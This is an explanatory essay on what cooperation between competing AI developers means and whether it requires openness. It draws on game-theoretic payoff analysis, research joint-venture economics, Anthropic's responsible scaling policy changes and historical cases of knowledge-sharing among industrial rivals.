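# What cooperation between AI developers means, and whether it requires openness

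## What cooperation and openness each mean

Cooperation between AI developers means that organisations competing to build advanced artificial intelligence act to bring about a result they all prefer, even though each could gain by acting otherwise. Openness means making information, software or models available to others. Cooperation concerns how developers treat one another's interests, while openness concerns who gets to know or use what, though the two are often presented as a single request.

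A developer here means an organisation that trains advanced AI models, usually a company competing with others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It produces ideas about how to design and train a model, the code that carries out the training, and the data the model trains on. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer also builds up methods for making models safe, results of tests that show what a model can do and where it fails, and plans, including what to build next and when to release it. A rival that obtains the weights can run the model itself, rather than just learn something about it, as it would from a test result.

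Being first is profitable even where no patent protects an idea. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives several reasons. Copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator has no competitors for a while even after publishing it. A company that learns before anyone else that a technology has become feasible can trade on the knowledge. It may also own something the idea makes more valuable, just as a mining company that already holds ore profits from a new extraction technique. The prospect of a lead makes a developer reluctant to slow down as well as to publish, since a few months of extra testing may let someone else get there first.

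### Cooperation, and three things it resembles

The most general definition of cooperation comes from research on AI systems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes problems of cooperation as those in which agents, which may be people, machines, firms or states, seek ways to improve their joint welfare. These situations are problems because the agents could do better together but cannot easily do so.

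How hard it is to cooperate depends on how far the agents' interests agree. At one extreme, whatever benefits one agent benefits the rest. At the other, cooperation is impossible because one agent's gain is always another's loss. Most situations fall in between. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the simplest games, in which two players each have two options. There are 144 distinct games of this kind if one records only how each player ranks the four outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Two companies can therefore compete fiercely for customers and still have something to cooperate on.

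Suppose two developers are each about to release a model, and each can spend another month testing it first. If both test, each values the outcome at 3. If both skip the testing, each values it at 2. If only one tests, it loses ground and gets 1, while the other gets 4. Each does better by skipping, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), but both are worse off if both skip than if both test. This is a collective action problem. Here, cooperating means testing and defecting means skipping. A cooperative developer is disposed to test, usually on condition that the other does too. Some writers define cooperation between developers more narrowly, as keeping up investment in safety, but the general definition would fit any conduct where the incentives have this structure.

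Coordination is easier. Suppose the same two companies want a common format for reporting dangerous incidents. Each will accept either format as long as the other uses it too, and neither gains by switching once they have settled on one, so they only need to match their plans. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in discussing how to train artificial agents, treats games of pure common interest as particularly easy for this reason, and says they leave out the harder problems of cooperation. An agreement to test for another month needs more than matched plans, because each company has a reason to break it.

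Collaboration is joint work, and it often accompanies cooperation, but either can occur alone. Two firms may collaborate without cooperating when they build a product together under a contract that pays each for its part and leaves neither tempted to cheat. Firms that never work together can still cooperate, for example if each holds back a risky product because the other is doing the same.

Collusion is cooperation at the expense of people outside the group. The general definition of cooperation allows this because it refers only to the joint welfare of the agents who cooperate, so cooperation does not necessarily benefit the public. Dafoe and colleagues give the examples of bidders who rig an auction, firms that agree on a pricing strategy, and students who share answers during an examination. The students collude by sharing information, which shows that openness within a group can be the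 means by which it harms everyone else.

The same paper lists what agents need to cooperate: understanding of one another's aims and abilities, communication, commitments that others can believe, and institutions such as norms or laws. Understanding and communication involve information. Commitment is different, as one of the paper's traffic examples shows. A driver in a busy lane is willing to let another car in if it will keep moving across and not stay in front. The driver already knows where the other car is trying to go but needs a reason to believe that it will do as it signals, and more information about the car or its owner might not provide one.

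### What is open, how far, and to whom

"Openness" in AI covers several practices that a developer can adopt separately. Bostrom lists openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and organisational goals, and adds that the word can also describe a generally non-proprietary way of working. Science here means the algorithms and insights that researchers would put in a paper. Openness about capabilities means telling others what one's systems can do, and a developer can do this without revealing how the systems do it.

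In the short essay *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016) sorts such information into two groups, technical (papers, data and code) and strategic (goals, forecasts, timelines and the composition of ethics boards). The mention of ethics boards introduces a further kind of openness, about governance, which covers who makes decisions inside a company and who can overrule them. Krakovna's main point is that openness is not a single scale, so a developer can decide differently for each kind of information. For example, she suggests publishing the code that specifies a system's goals while withholding the code by which it learns to achieve them.

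Each kind of openness also comes in degrees, and Bostrom treats openness as a vector with a separate quantity for each kind. When he wrote, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest research at conferences and sometimes released the code. He considered this a high degree of openness, but pointed out that a laboratory could go much further by hiring out its staff as consultants to other groups, or by installing cameras and microphones that let outsiders follow its research conversations and management meetings.

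Weights do not appear in that list, but they have since become central. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires the code, the weights (also called parameters) and information about the training data, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) report in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that critics faulted the definition for not requiring the training data itself, and that there is no consensus on what openness in AI means. Many models that developers advertise as open come with restrictions on use, or without the training code or data. A person who has only a model's weights and code can run it but may be unable to properly study how it was made. Someone who downloads a model can also use it privately and independently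 of the company, while someone who queries it on the company's servers depends on the company for every answer.

The word also doesn't specify who receives the information. A developer could share it with at least four audiences, which can use it in very different ways.

A developer can publish to everyone. The Open Source Initiative's definition assumes this, because it lets anyone use the work for any purpose. Publication reaches customers, scientists, rivals and criminals, and the developer cannot recall weights that strangers have downloaded.

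A developer can share with chosen rivals. Economists have studied this arrangement as the research joint venture, an agreement between competing firms about their research. O'Sullivan's *Less Is More?* analyses ventures whose members tell one another everything they discover and tell non-members nothing. O'Sullivan is concerned that such ventures may keep new firms out of the market.

A developer can also let an independent evaluator examine its models or interview its staff to check its safety claims. The evaluator may see a great deal, but it does not build a competing product, and it can publish its verdict without the evidence behind it. Or the developer can report to a government. A government is not a competitor in the ordinary sense either, but it can require disclosure and penalise a company for what it discloses.

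What a company shares and whom it shares it with can vary independently, so two companies can each be more open than the other in different ways. One might publish no research but give an evaluator full access to its laboratory, while another might release its model weights publicly but tell nobody what it plans to train next. Calling either company "open" or "closed" conveys very little without specifying about what and to whom.

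### Coordinating and sharing as separate choices

Economists who study industrial research distinguished cooperation from information-sharing well before the question arose for AI companies. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, modelled firms that first do research to lower their production costs and then compete to sell their goods. The firms can set their research spending separately, each to maximise its own profit, or jointly, to maximise their combined profit. They can also share their results fully or keep them private, apart from whatever leaks out. These two choices give four regimes, and the firms compete for sales in all of them.

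Joint setting of research spending is more than coordination in the sense of matching plans. A firm could usually raise its own profit by departing from the jointly chosen amount, so a firm that keeps to it is cooperating. An agreed pause in AI development is an extreme case, in which the developers jointly set some part of their research at zero. Each regime has a rough counterpart among AI developers:

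| | Results stay private | Results are shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Each firm sets its own research effort** | Two developers race in secret | One company, on its own initiative, releases its weights |
| **The firms set research effort together** | Developers agree to pause, and an outsider checks that they do | Developers test models jointly and exchange the results |

The economic model differs from these AI cases in some ways. Firms in the model share with each other, whereas a company that releases its weights shares in only one direction. They also agree on their whole research budget, while joint testing may cover only a small part of what two developers do. And a pause checked by an outsider does share some information, since it shows that each party is keeping its word, but it need not reveal any research results.

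Sharing without coordination did worst in the model. Kamien and colleagues found that when firms pool their results but set their research budgets separately, technology improves less and prices are higher than when they do their research independently. Sharing with coordination did best, giving the largest total benefit to buyers and sellers when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and in most cases when they compete by choosing prices. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, restate that prices are lower and profits higher when firms do both than when they only share, only coordinate, or do neither. They add that in some circumstances, prices are lower when an industry is split into exactly two competing groups that each share and coordinate than when a single group contains every firm.

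The secret race and coordination without sharing fall between these extremes, and which serves the public better depends on how much research leaks. O'Sullivan describes this pattern in an earlier model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, whose results he considers identical to those of 1992. When little leaks, firms that compete in research spend heavily on it, and buyers gain more from the resulting output than the firms would have gained by coordinating. When a lot leaks, each firm spends less for fear of helping its rival, and coordination brings lower prices as well as higher profits.

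The reason sharing alone can do so badly is free-riding, which is easiest to see in the algebra of a later variant. Yang, in *Research Joint Ventures and Cartels in International Product R&D* (2019), considers two firms whose research improves the quality of their products. If firm 1 spends R₁ on research and firm 2 spends R₂, the quality of firm 1's product is

u₁ = e × (R₁^¼ + s × R₂^¼),

where e measures how productive research is and s, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the rival's results that reaches firm 1. The fourth roots express diminishing returns. Full sharing sets s to 1. Yang then works out what each firm spends once both have adjusted to each other. Let K stand for a quantity that depends on the size of the market, production costs and the similarity of the products. Firms that share and decide separately spend 4K each. Firms that share and decide jointly spend 16K.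 Firms that decide jointly without sharing spend (1 + s)⁴ × K, which is only K if nothing leaks.

The fourfold gap between the two sharing regimes comes entirely from whether firms count each other's profit when they choose how much research to do. With full sharing, a firm's research improves both products equally. A firm that decides alone counts only its own profit, while firms that decide together count both. Counting both doubles the return on each unit of research, and with these diminishing returns, a doubled return justifies four times the spending. So openness weakens each firm's incentive to do research, and deciding jointly restores it.

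As in the 1992 model, Yang finds that firms that both share and coordinate produce the best products and earn the highest profits. But sharing alone no longer gives the worst outcome for technology. Product quality is lowest under independent research if leakage is strong, and under coordination without sharing if leakage is weak. The harm done by sharing alone therefore depends on the model's assumptions.

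These rankings also do not carry over to AI unchanged. The models treat every technical improvement as a benefit and leave out accidents that injure people outside the market, so an agreed pause would look like pure waste in them. Someone who believes that AI is advancing too fast to be safe would want to reorder the four regimes, and might count a fall in research spending in a regime's favour. The distinction between the two choices would still hold, because it depends only on what the firms do, not on whether the outcome is good.

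### Three claims about how they are related

People who link cooperation with openness may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims call for different evidence.

The boldest claim, that cooperation is openness and a developer fails to cooperate to the extent that it doesn't publish or share its work, is false on the general definition. Companies that keep an agreed pause are cooperating even if their research stays private, and a company may publish for reasons that have nothing to do with its rivals' welfare. Bostrom notes that able researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them publish, so a company that competes for talent has a selfish motive to be open. Anyone who equates cooperation with openness therefore needs a narrower definition of cooperation, or an argument that in AI, sharing is the most important thing competitors can do for one another.

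A more modest claim is that cooperation needs some openness. In the example of the two developers and the month of testing, a developer that tests only if the other does needs a way to tell whether the other has tested. A yes or no from a trusted inspector may be enough, or the developer may need to know how its rival's models work and how close the rival is to finishing the next one. The disagreement is over which information is necessary and who has to receive it.

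The remaining claim is that cooperative developers tend to share more than others do. This could be true even if cooperation didn't require sharing, for instance because companies that trust one another have less reason for secrecy. Research on joint ventures offers limited support. In *Information Sharing, Research Coordination and Membership of Research Joint Ventures* (2002), Barba Navaretti, Bussoli and colleagues treat the design of research, the amount of research and the sharing of results as three separate decisions. They argue that firms with complementary products may give away their findings without any agreement, because each gains when the other's product improves. Firms with substitute products will not, so an agreement to cooperate leads them to share findings they would otherwise keep to themselves. They tested the theory on European ventures under the Eureka programme and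 found that the partners mostly made substitute products. AI developers whose assistants compete for the same users resemble these firms.

The resemblance is only partial. The European data show which firms form research ventures, and those ventures exist to pool research, so the data cannot show whether firms that cooperate in other ways, such as by holding back a dangerous product, also become more forthcoming. In AI, cooperative developers might even be less forthcoming. A developer that cares about the common result and believes that certain findings would help others build dangerous systems has a cooperative reason to keep those findings to itself.

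## The view that cooperation means keeping up safety while still competing

A narrower meaning of cooperation concerns how carefully a developer works rather than what it shares. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who were working with OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company cooperates with its rivals by developing AI responsibly, which it can do while still trying to beat them. Responsible development means testing a system's safety and security while building it, studying its likely effects on society before releasing it, and being willing to delay or abandon it if it proves too dangerous.

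### Why racing companies may spend too little on safety

Companies in most industries have commercial reasons to make safe products. Customers pay less for dangerous goods, courts make sellers compensate the people they injure, and regulators can impose fines. Askell and colleagues think these reasons are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and even its developer may be unable to predict how it will fail. Many of the harms fall on people who never bought the product, such as defendants whom a biased risk-assessment tool wrongly rates as dangerous. A disaster could also cost more than the company responsible can pay.

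Competition weakens the incentives further, because it turns safety work into a collective action problem. If one of several companies building similar systems cuts its testing, it becomes more likely to finish first, which gives the others a reason to cut their testing too. If they do, the companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth it.

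The companies would therefore prefer that everyone spent more on safety, even if they cared only about profit. Companies in a price war would similarly prefer to end it, but a price war benefits customers, and competition law exists partly to prevent firms from agreeing to end one. A race to cut safety work harms the public as well as the companies, so Askell and colleagues think the public should want the companies to escape it.

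Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from being first, yet they don't generally race to sell untested drugs. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which have together raised the lowest standard of safety on which a drug company can compete. So the problem in AI is competition without such a minimum standard, rather than competition itself.

The argument also assumes that being first is at least moderately valuable. Askell and colleagues admit that this may be false, since late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that late entrants often do better. They present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast. The argument does not require the race to end, because companies that expect to compete indefinitely still have a reason to hurry if they are close together. A company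 with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

### What counts as cooperating

On this view, companies that cooperate stop competing over how little they can spend on safety but still compete on everything else. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for a general audience, likewise says that developers cooperate by taking appropriate precautions and need not stop competing. This requires much less of a company than OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start assisting it, if the rival came close to building highly capable general AI first.

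Askell and colleagues define cooperation in two ways that don't quite agree. In their introduction, companies cooperate when they "develop AI responsibly with the understanding that others will do likewise". Later, in discussing incentives, they say a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it does not. A developer might test its models thoroughly because its founders think this is right, while fully expecting its rivals to cut corners. It would be cooperating under the later definition but not the earlier one, because it has no understanding with anyone.

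The difference affects how closely cooperation is tied to openness. A company could keep up its safety spending in secret, knowing nothing about its rivals. An understanding that others will do the same needs a basis, such as a promise, a record of past behaviour or an inspection. The two definitions are compatible if the later one describes the act of cooperating and the one in the introduction describes cooperation that depends on what others do. Most of the paper is about conditional cooperation, because a company that will be careful whatever others do does not need persuading.

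### When cooperating pays

Askell and colleagues use a simple two-player game to work out when a self-interested company would cooperate. The letters in this table are the payoffs to one company, which depend on its own choice and its rival's:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

The company does not know what its rival will do. If p is the probability it assigns to the rival cooperating, then cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

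p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

(A footnote in the paper appears to swap b and c when listing what encourages cooperation, but the table and this condition make clear what each letter means.) Rearranging the condition gives p × (a − c) > (1 − p) × (d − b). The left side is what the company gains by being careful when its rival is too, multiplied by the chance that the rival is careful. The right side is what it loses by being the only careful one, multiplied by the chance that the rival is not careful.

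Suppose that a = 10, b = 0, c = 7 and d = 4. Cooperation then pays if 3p is greater than 4(1 − p), which means that p must exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. A company that gives its rival even odds of cooperating will defect, though both would get 10 by cooperating and only 4 by defecting. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a change in one of the five quantities:

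| Factor | What changes | Change in the example | Cooperation pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | p from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.57, as before |
| Shared upside | a rises | a from 10 to 12 | 0.44 |
| Low exposure | b rises | b from 0 to 2 | 0.40 |
| Low advantage | c falls | c from 7 to 5 | 0.44 |
| Shared downside | d falls | d from 4 to 2 | 0.40 |

High trust helps the company reach the threshold, while the other factors lower it. OpenAI illustrates low exposure with the European Union's requirement that electronics use lead-free solder. A manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that didn't, because the other could not sell its products in the EU. OpenAI illustrates a low advantage from defecting with USB connectors, where a company that departs from the standard gains little because its product will not fit most devices. Shared downside is the least intuitive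 factor. The worse the companies expect an unrestrained race to be for all of them, the more willing each should be to take a chance on cooperating.

Suppose that defecting against a cooperating rival is worth 12 instead of 7, and the other payoffs are as they were at first. By defecting, the company gets 12 rather than 10 if its rival cooperates, and 4 rather than 0 if its rival defects. For cooperation to be the better choice, p would have to exceed 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test for another month has the same structure. Information that raises trust cannot help, because even a company that is certain of its rival's good faith does better by defecting. So before asking how open developers should be, one needs to know whether they would want to cooperate with a rival they trusted completely.

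The single game is too pessimistic in one respect, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. A real race unfolds over many interactions, and each company can respond to what the other did before. A company's best choice then depends on how likely its rival is to cooperate if the company does, and to defect if the company doesn't. If the payoffs are totals over a long race and the rival matches the company's conduct with probability r, then even when c is 12, cooperating yields 10r and defecting yields 4r + 12(1 − r), so cooperating is better if r exceeds two-thirds. A rival can match only conduct it can observe. Information can therefore help in the harder case too, but there it works by exposing defection in time for others to respond.

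### How much openness this requires

Askell and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs some openness but rarely full openness. They consider openness about beliefs, actions and plans essential to trust, and say that where no regulation exists, companies must be able to show one another that they are following appropriate norms. A company can do this by publishing the principles that guide its decisions, explaining why it released or withheld a model, letting visitors into its laboratory, or opening individual systems to detailed scrutiny. Most of this information is about the company's conduct and would be of limited use to a competitor trying to build a stronger model.

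They also say that a company should not release private data or systems that people could easily misuse, and that it has legitimate reasons to withhold code closely tied to its own infrastructure. Full transparency also does not guarantee accountability, since outsiders may be unable to interpret what they see.

They recommend that companies increase their openness step by step, each responding to the other. If a company disclosed everything at once, a rival could take the information and give nothing back. If it discloses a little and waits for the rival to do the same, it risks only its latest disclosure, and a rival that stops reciprocating receives nothing more. This approach seems well suited to records of safety spending or visits by outside inspectors, which a company can extend gradually. It suits a valuable research idea less well, because a single disclosure may give away most of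 the idea's value.

Cooperation on safety may also need a government regulator that can enforce it. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares its evaluations within the industry. Chemical companies in the United States run a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider INPO the more successful. They tentatively credit INPO's agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can check on the programme and impose serious penalties. Responsible Care has no such agreement.

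In the terms of the game, inspection raises p and penalties lower c and d, and INPO uses both. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two programmes are in industries that differ in many other ways, and the paper's explanation is tentative. But the comparison fits the arithmetic above, in which trust alone cannot secure cooperation when the reward for defecting is high enough. It also shows that competitors can share a good deal of safety information without making it public.

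### Who decides what is acceptable

The view needs a standard for how much investment in safety is enough. Askell and colleagues say that a company has developed a system responsibly if its risks are at levels "most people would consider tolerable" and the evidence for this is also acceptable. But most people can't assess that evidence, and one reason they give for expecting the market to fail is that buyers struggle to do so. Each company is likely to judge for itself whether it meets the standard, so two developers could each believe that they are cooperating and that the other is not.

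Anthropic's experience illustrates how hard it is to set a standard. Since 2023 its policy has required stricter safeguards when its models' capabilities reach certain thresholds. In a post on the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says these thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk of helping someone make a weapon. But passing did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

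In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It proposes that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. This would settle who judges, but the judges would still have to apply the same ambiguous tests.

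Askell and colleagues list other ways their analysis is too simple. It treats cooperation as all or nothing, although companies can invest any amount in safety. It assumes that each company understands perfectly what the other does and says, but an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken it. It also assumes that companies choose whether to defect, but a company may spend too little on safety because it failed to foresee the consequences.

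Anthropic recorded some minor examples in an October 2024 review of its own compliance. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. But a test that understates what a model can do could lead a company to unknowingly adopt weaker safeguards than it intended.

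Unintended defection is a problem for the view, because changing a company's incentives does little good if the company doesn't know it is defecting. It may need to learn how to test its models better, and a rival could help with that. Askell and colleagues recommend joint safety research between companies, provided it complies with competition law, and unintended failures strengthen the case for it. Such failures also make it risky to punish every lapse. A rival that sees a missed deadline may be unable to tell whether the company was careless or deliberately cutting corners, and if it retaliates, both sides can lose trust in each other. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can prevent this.

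### Restraint on condition that others show it

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 closely follows the logic of the game. The previous policy, as Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge, and that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

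Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. In Askell and colleagues' analysis, a company that is careful alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Anthropic goes further and claims that the world could also end up less safe. This claim is convenient for a company that wants to continue, and it depends on how much the company's safety research would achieve and how much its own models would speed up the race.

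Some commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can also make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could implement at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

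These conditions correspond to some of the five factors. A company with a long lead has low exposure, because it can slow down without being overtaken. Strong evidence about every competitor means high trust. When Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one serious competitor is careless, none of the commitments requires it to pause, though Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to do so.

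The change made Anthropic's restraint more dependent on information about its rivals. Unlike an unconditional pledge, the new commitments require the company to know how close its competitors are to building a comparable model and how well they have contained the risks. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to determine which scenario applies. Without that information, a conditional cooperator may end up behaving much like a defector.

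But the old pledge was less absolute than it appeared. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. There is also some evidence that acting first had worked. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its original policy, although this is the company's own account of its influence.

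Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described one way such influence could work. He asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, a careful company gains staff even when its rivals are careless, which raises b. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this effect is real. But he objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that the standards it sets are still much too low.

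In July 2026, employees across the industry described the same problem in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed when its organisers published that count. They warned that automating AI research could make capabilities advance faster than people can understand or control, and that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and notes that the letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

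John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. People at each company learn that people at the others share their concern, and that the others know this too. Askell and colleagues had argued that such knowledge can be critical for starting to cooperate. The letter shows that many insiders would value a workable way to slow down together, but it is weaker evidence about p, because signing is easy and employees' signatures do not bind their employers.

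Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the letter as evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. If that is literally correct, c exceeds a, and the companies need more than assurance about one another's intentions. If instead companies would slow down once they knew their rivals were doing the same, assurance could be enough. The letter is consistent with both cases, because a company in either position would complain of pressure not to slow down alone. The request for tools also makes sense in both, since companies need a way to check one another, whether for reassurance or to trigger penalties.

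At least one developer has shown restraint without any agreement. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. It continued smaller-scale research in the meantime. Anthropic was cooperating in the sense that it kept investing in safety, but it had no mutual understanding with its rivals that they would also wait. A company near the front takes only a limited risk of falling behind when it delays briefly, so this case is weak evidence about whether Anthropic could sustain a long delay.

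Amodei did not think voluntary restraint would be enough. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Leading developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but by early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement. In this respect, the accord resembles Responsible Care more than INPO.

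When defecting against a careful rival is worth 12 in the game, no amount of trust is enough to make cooperation the better choice, but a penalty can be. A penalty of 3 for defecting reduces c to 9 and d to 1, which makes cooperation better if p exceeds one half. A penalty of 5 makes cooperation better whatever the rival does. These are expected penalties, so a company with an even chance of being caught would need to face a penalty of 10 for the same deterrent effect as a penalty of 5 that was certain. The regulator or its inspectors would need to see enough of each company's work to detect defection, but the companies would not have to show that work to one another.

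## The view that working in the open is how developers cooperate

A more demanding view is that developers cooperate by publishing their findings, code and models so that others can build on them. On this view, a company that uses published work but hides its own is exploiting the rest, however careful it is about safety.

### Science as a common stock

The ideal of working in the open comes from science. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that scientific findings belong to the community, and that a scientist's claim to them "is limited to that of recognition and esteem". Bostrom, who quotes the passage, adds that later studies found very widespread support for this norm among scientists. He also points out that universities depend less than companies on profits from exclusive knowledge, so the norm is easier for them to follow.

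AI companies still rely heavily on work that others gave away. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, describe free software such as PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training models, as a pillar of AI research. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is a standard source of training data. If every developer shares its work, they can all avoid repeating one another's. But each can gain even more by using what others publish and keeping its own results private.

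This is a collective action problem, and a developer that keeps publishing despite it is cooperating in the general sense. Linåker and colleagues found, for example, that developers want good training datasets but are reluctant to release the ones they have spent time and money preparing, so they take more than they contribute.

### Competitors who shared what they knew

Companies in older industries have shared valuable knowledge with direct competitors. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at American minimills, steel plants that melt scrap instead of starting from iron ore. He picked the four largest firms and six others at random, and all ten said they traded know-how about their production methods. Some even trained competitors' workers free of charge. Von Hippel added an eleventh firm, Quanex, because managers elsewhere had named it as an exception.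 Quanex refused to trade and told him it had nothing to learn from the others.

The trade worked through personal contacts. An engineer with a problem would phone an engineer at another firm, who judged how much the answer mattered to his own firm's competitive position. If it was vital, he kept it to himself. If it was useful but not crucial, and the caller seemed likely to be helpful in future, he answered, and the caller owed him a favour. Nobody kept count of the favours, but managers insisted that they were trading knowledge, not giving it away. One at Bayou Steel said that the exchange "must be reciprocal".

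Engineers sometimes misjudged what their knowledge was worth. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because no other minimill could roll a certain shape. Ordinary wire rod then cost about $284 a ton to make. The firm apparently lost this advantage when its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

The minimills kept their know-how from firms outside the exchange, so their example shows that competitors can cooperate by sharing, but not that they need to publish. *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel* describes deliberately revealing knowledge to everyone as much more radical than trading it.

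A better precedent for publication comes from ironmakers in England's Cleveland district between 1850 and 1875, whose practice the economist Robert Allen described in 1983 as "collective invention". Firms that built taller furnaces, or blew hotter air into them, published their designs and results or presented them to professional societies. Competitors could then build on this work, and iron production became steadily more energy-efficient. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, makes a similar case about the steam engines that pumped water out of Cornish mines, and argues that this kind of sharing was a crucial source of innovation in the period.

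Von Hippel suspects that Allen's ironmakers were really trading. Historical records don't easily show what the firms withheld, or what they published only once it had lost its value. In preliminary interviews, von Hippel and his students found that trading was common among aerospace firms but rare or absent among makers of powdered metals. So the history shows that rivals can share to their mutual benefit, but it doesn't show that AI developers would.

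### Outside scrutiny and the spread of power

Openness might also make AI safer by letting outsiders look for faults. Bostrom observes that outsiders who can study a system may improve its capabilities as well as its safety, so access does not obviously favour either. But developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on what a system can do. If outsiders correct this bias, they improve safety more than capability. Outsiders may also care more about safety than the developer's own staff, who have selfish reasons to make the system powerful. If the developer is exceptionally altruistic, outsiders may instead care less about safety than its staff do, but Bostrom warns that most developers will think they are exceptionally altruistic.

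Outsiders do find faults in open models. Linåker and colleagues describe research on "glitch tokens", fragments of text that make a language model fail in unpredictable but repeatable ways. The researchers traced these failures partly to the model having had too little training on some fragments, which is much easier to check when the developer has released the training text. A developer at Ai2, a non-profit research institute, said the finding led to improvements in Ai2's models.

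This example concerns reliability, and such improvements may make a model more useful as well as safer. Linåker and colleagues found that the open developers they interviewed said little about safety, which they call striking. This is weak evidence that the developers neglect safety, because the interviews were about how and why they collaborate.

Another argument for openness is that it keeps a few people from controlling AI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom gives a simple model, which he admits is unrealistic, of how secrecy favours large groups. Suppose that building advanced AI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. In y years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability

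p = 1 − e^(−ry),

and finds all k ideas with probability p^k. A group of n researchers finds a given idea with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny), and all of them with probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed, and this ratio grows with the number of ideas.

If a lone researcher's chance of finding any one idea, p, is 0.1, then the chance that a group of ten finds it, q, is about 0.65. When everyone works in secret and AI requires three ideas, the group succeeds with probability 0.28 and the lone researcher with probability 0.001, so the group is about 276 times as likely to succeed. If two of the three ideas are already public, the group is only about 6.5 times as likely to find the last one.

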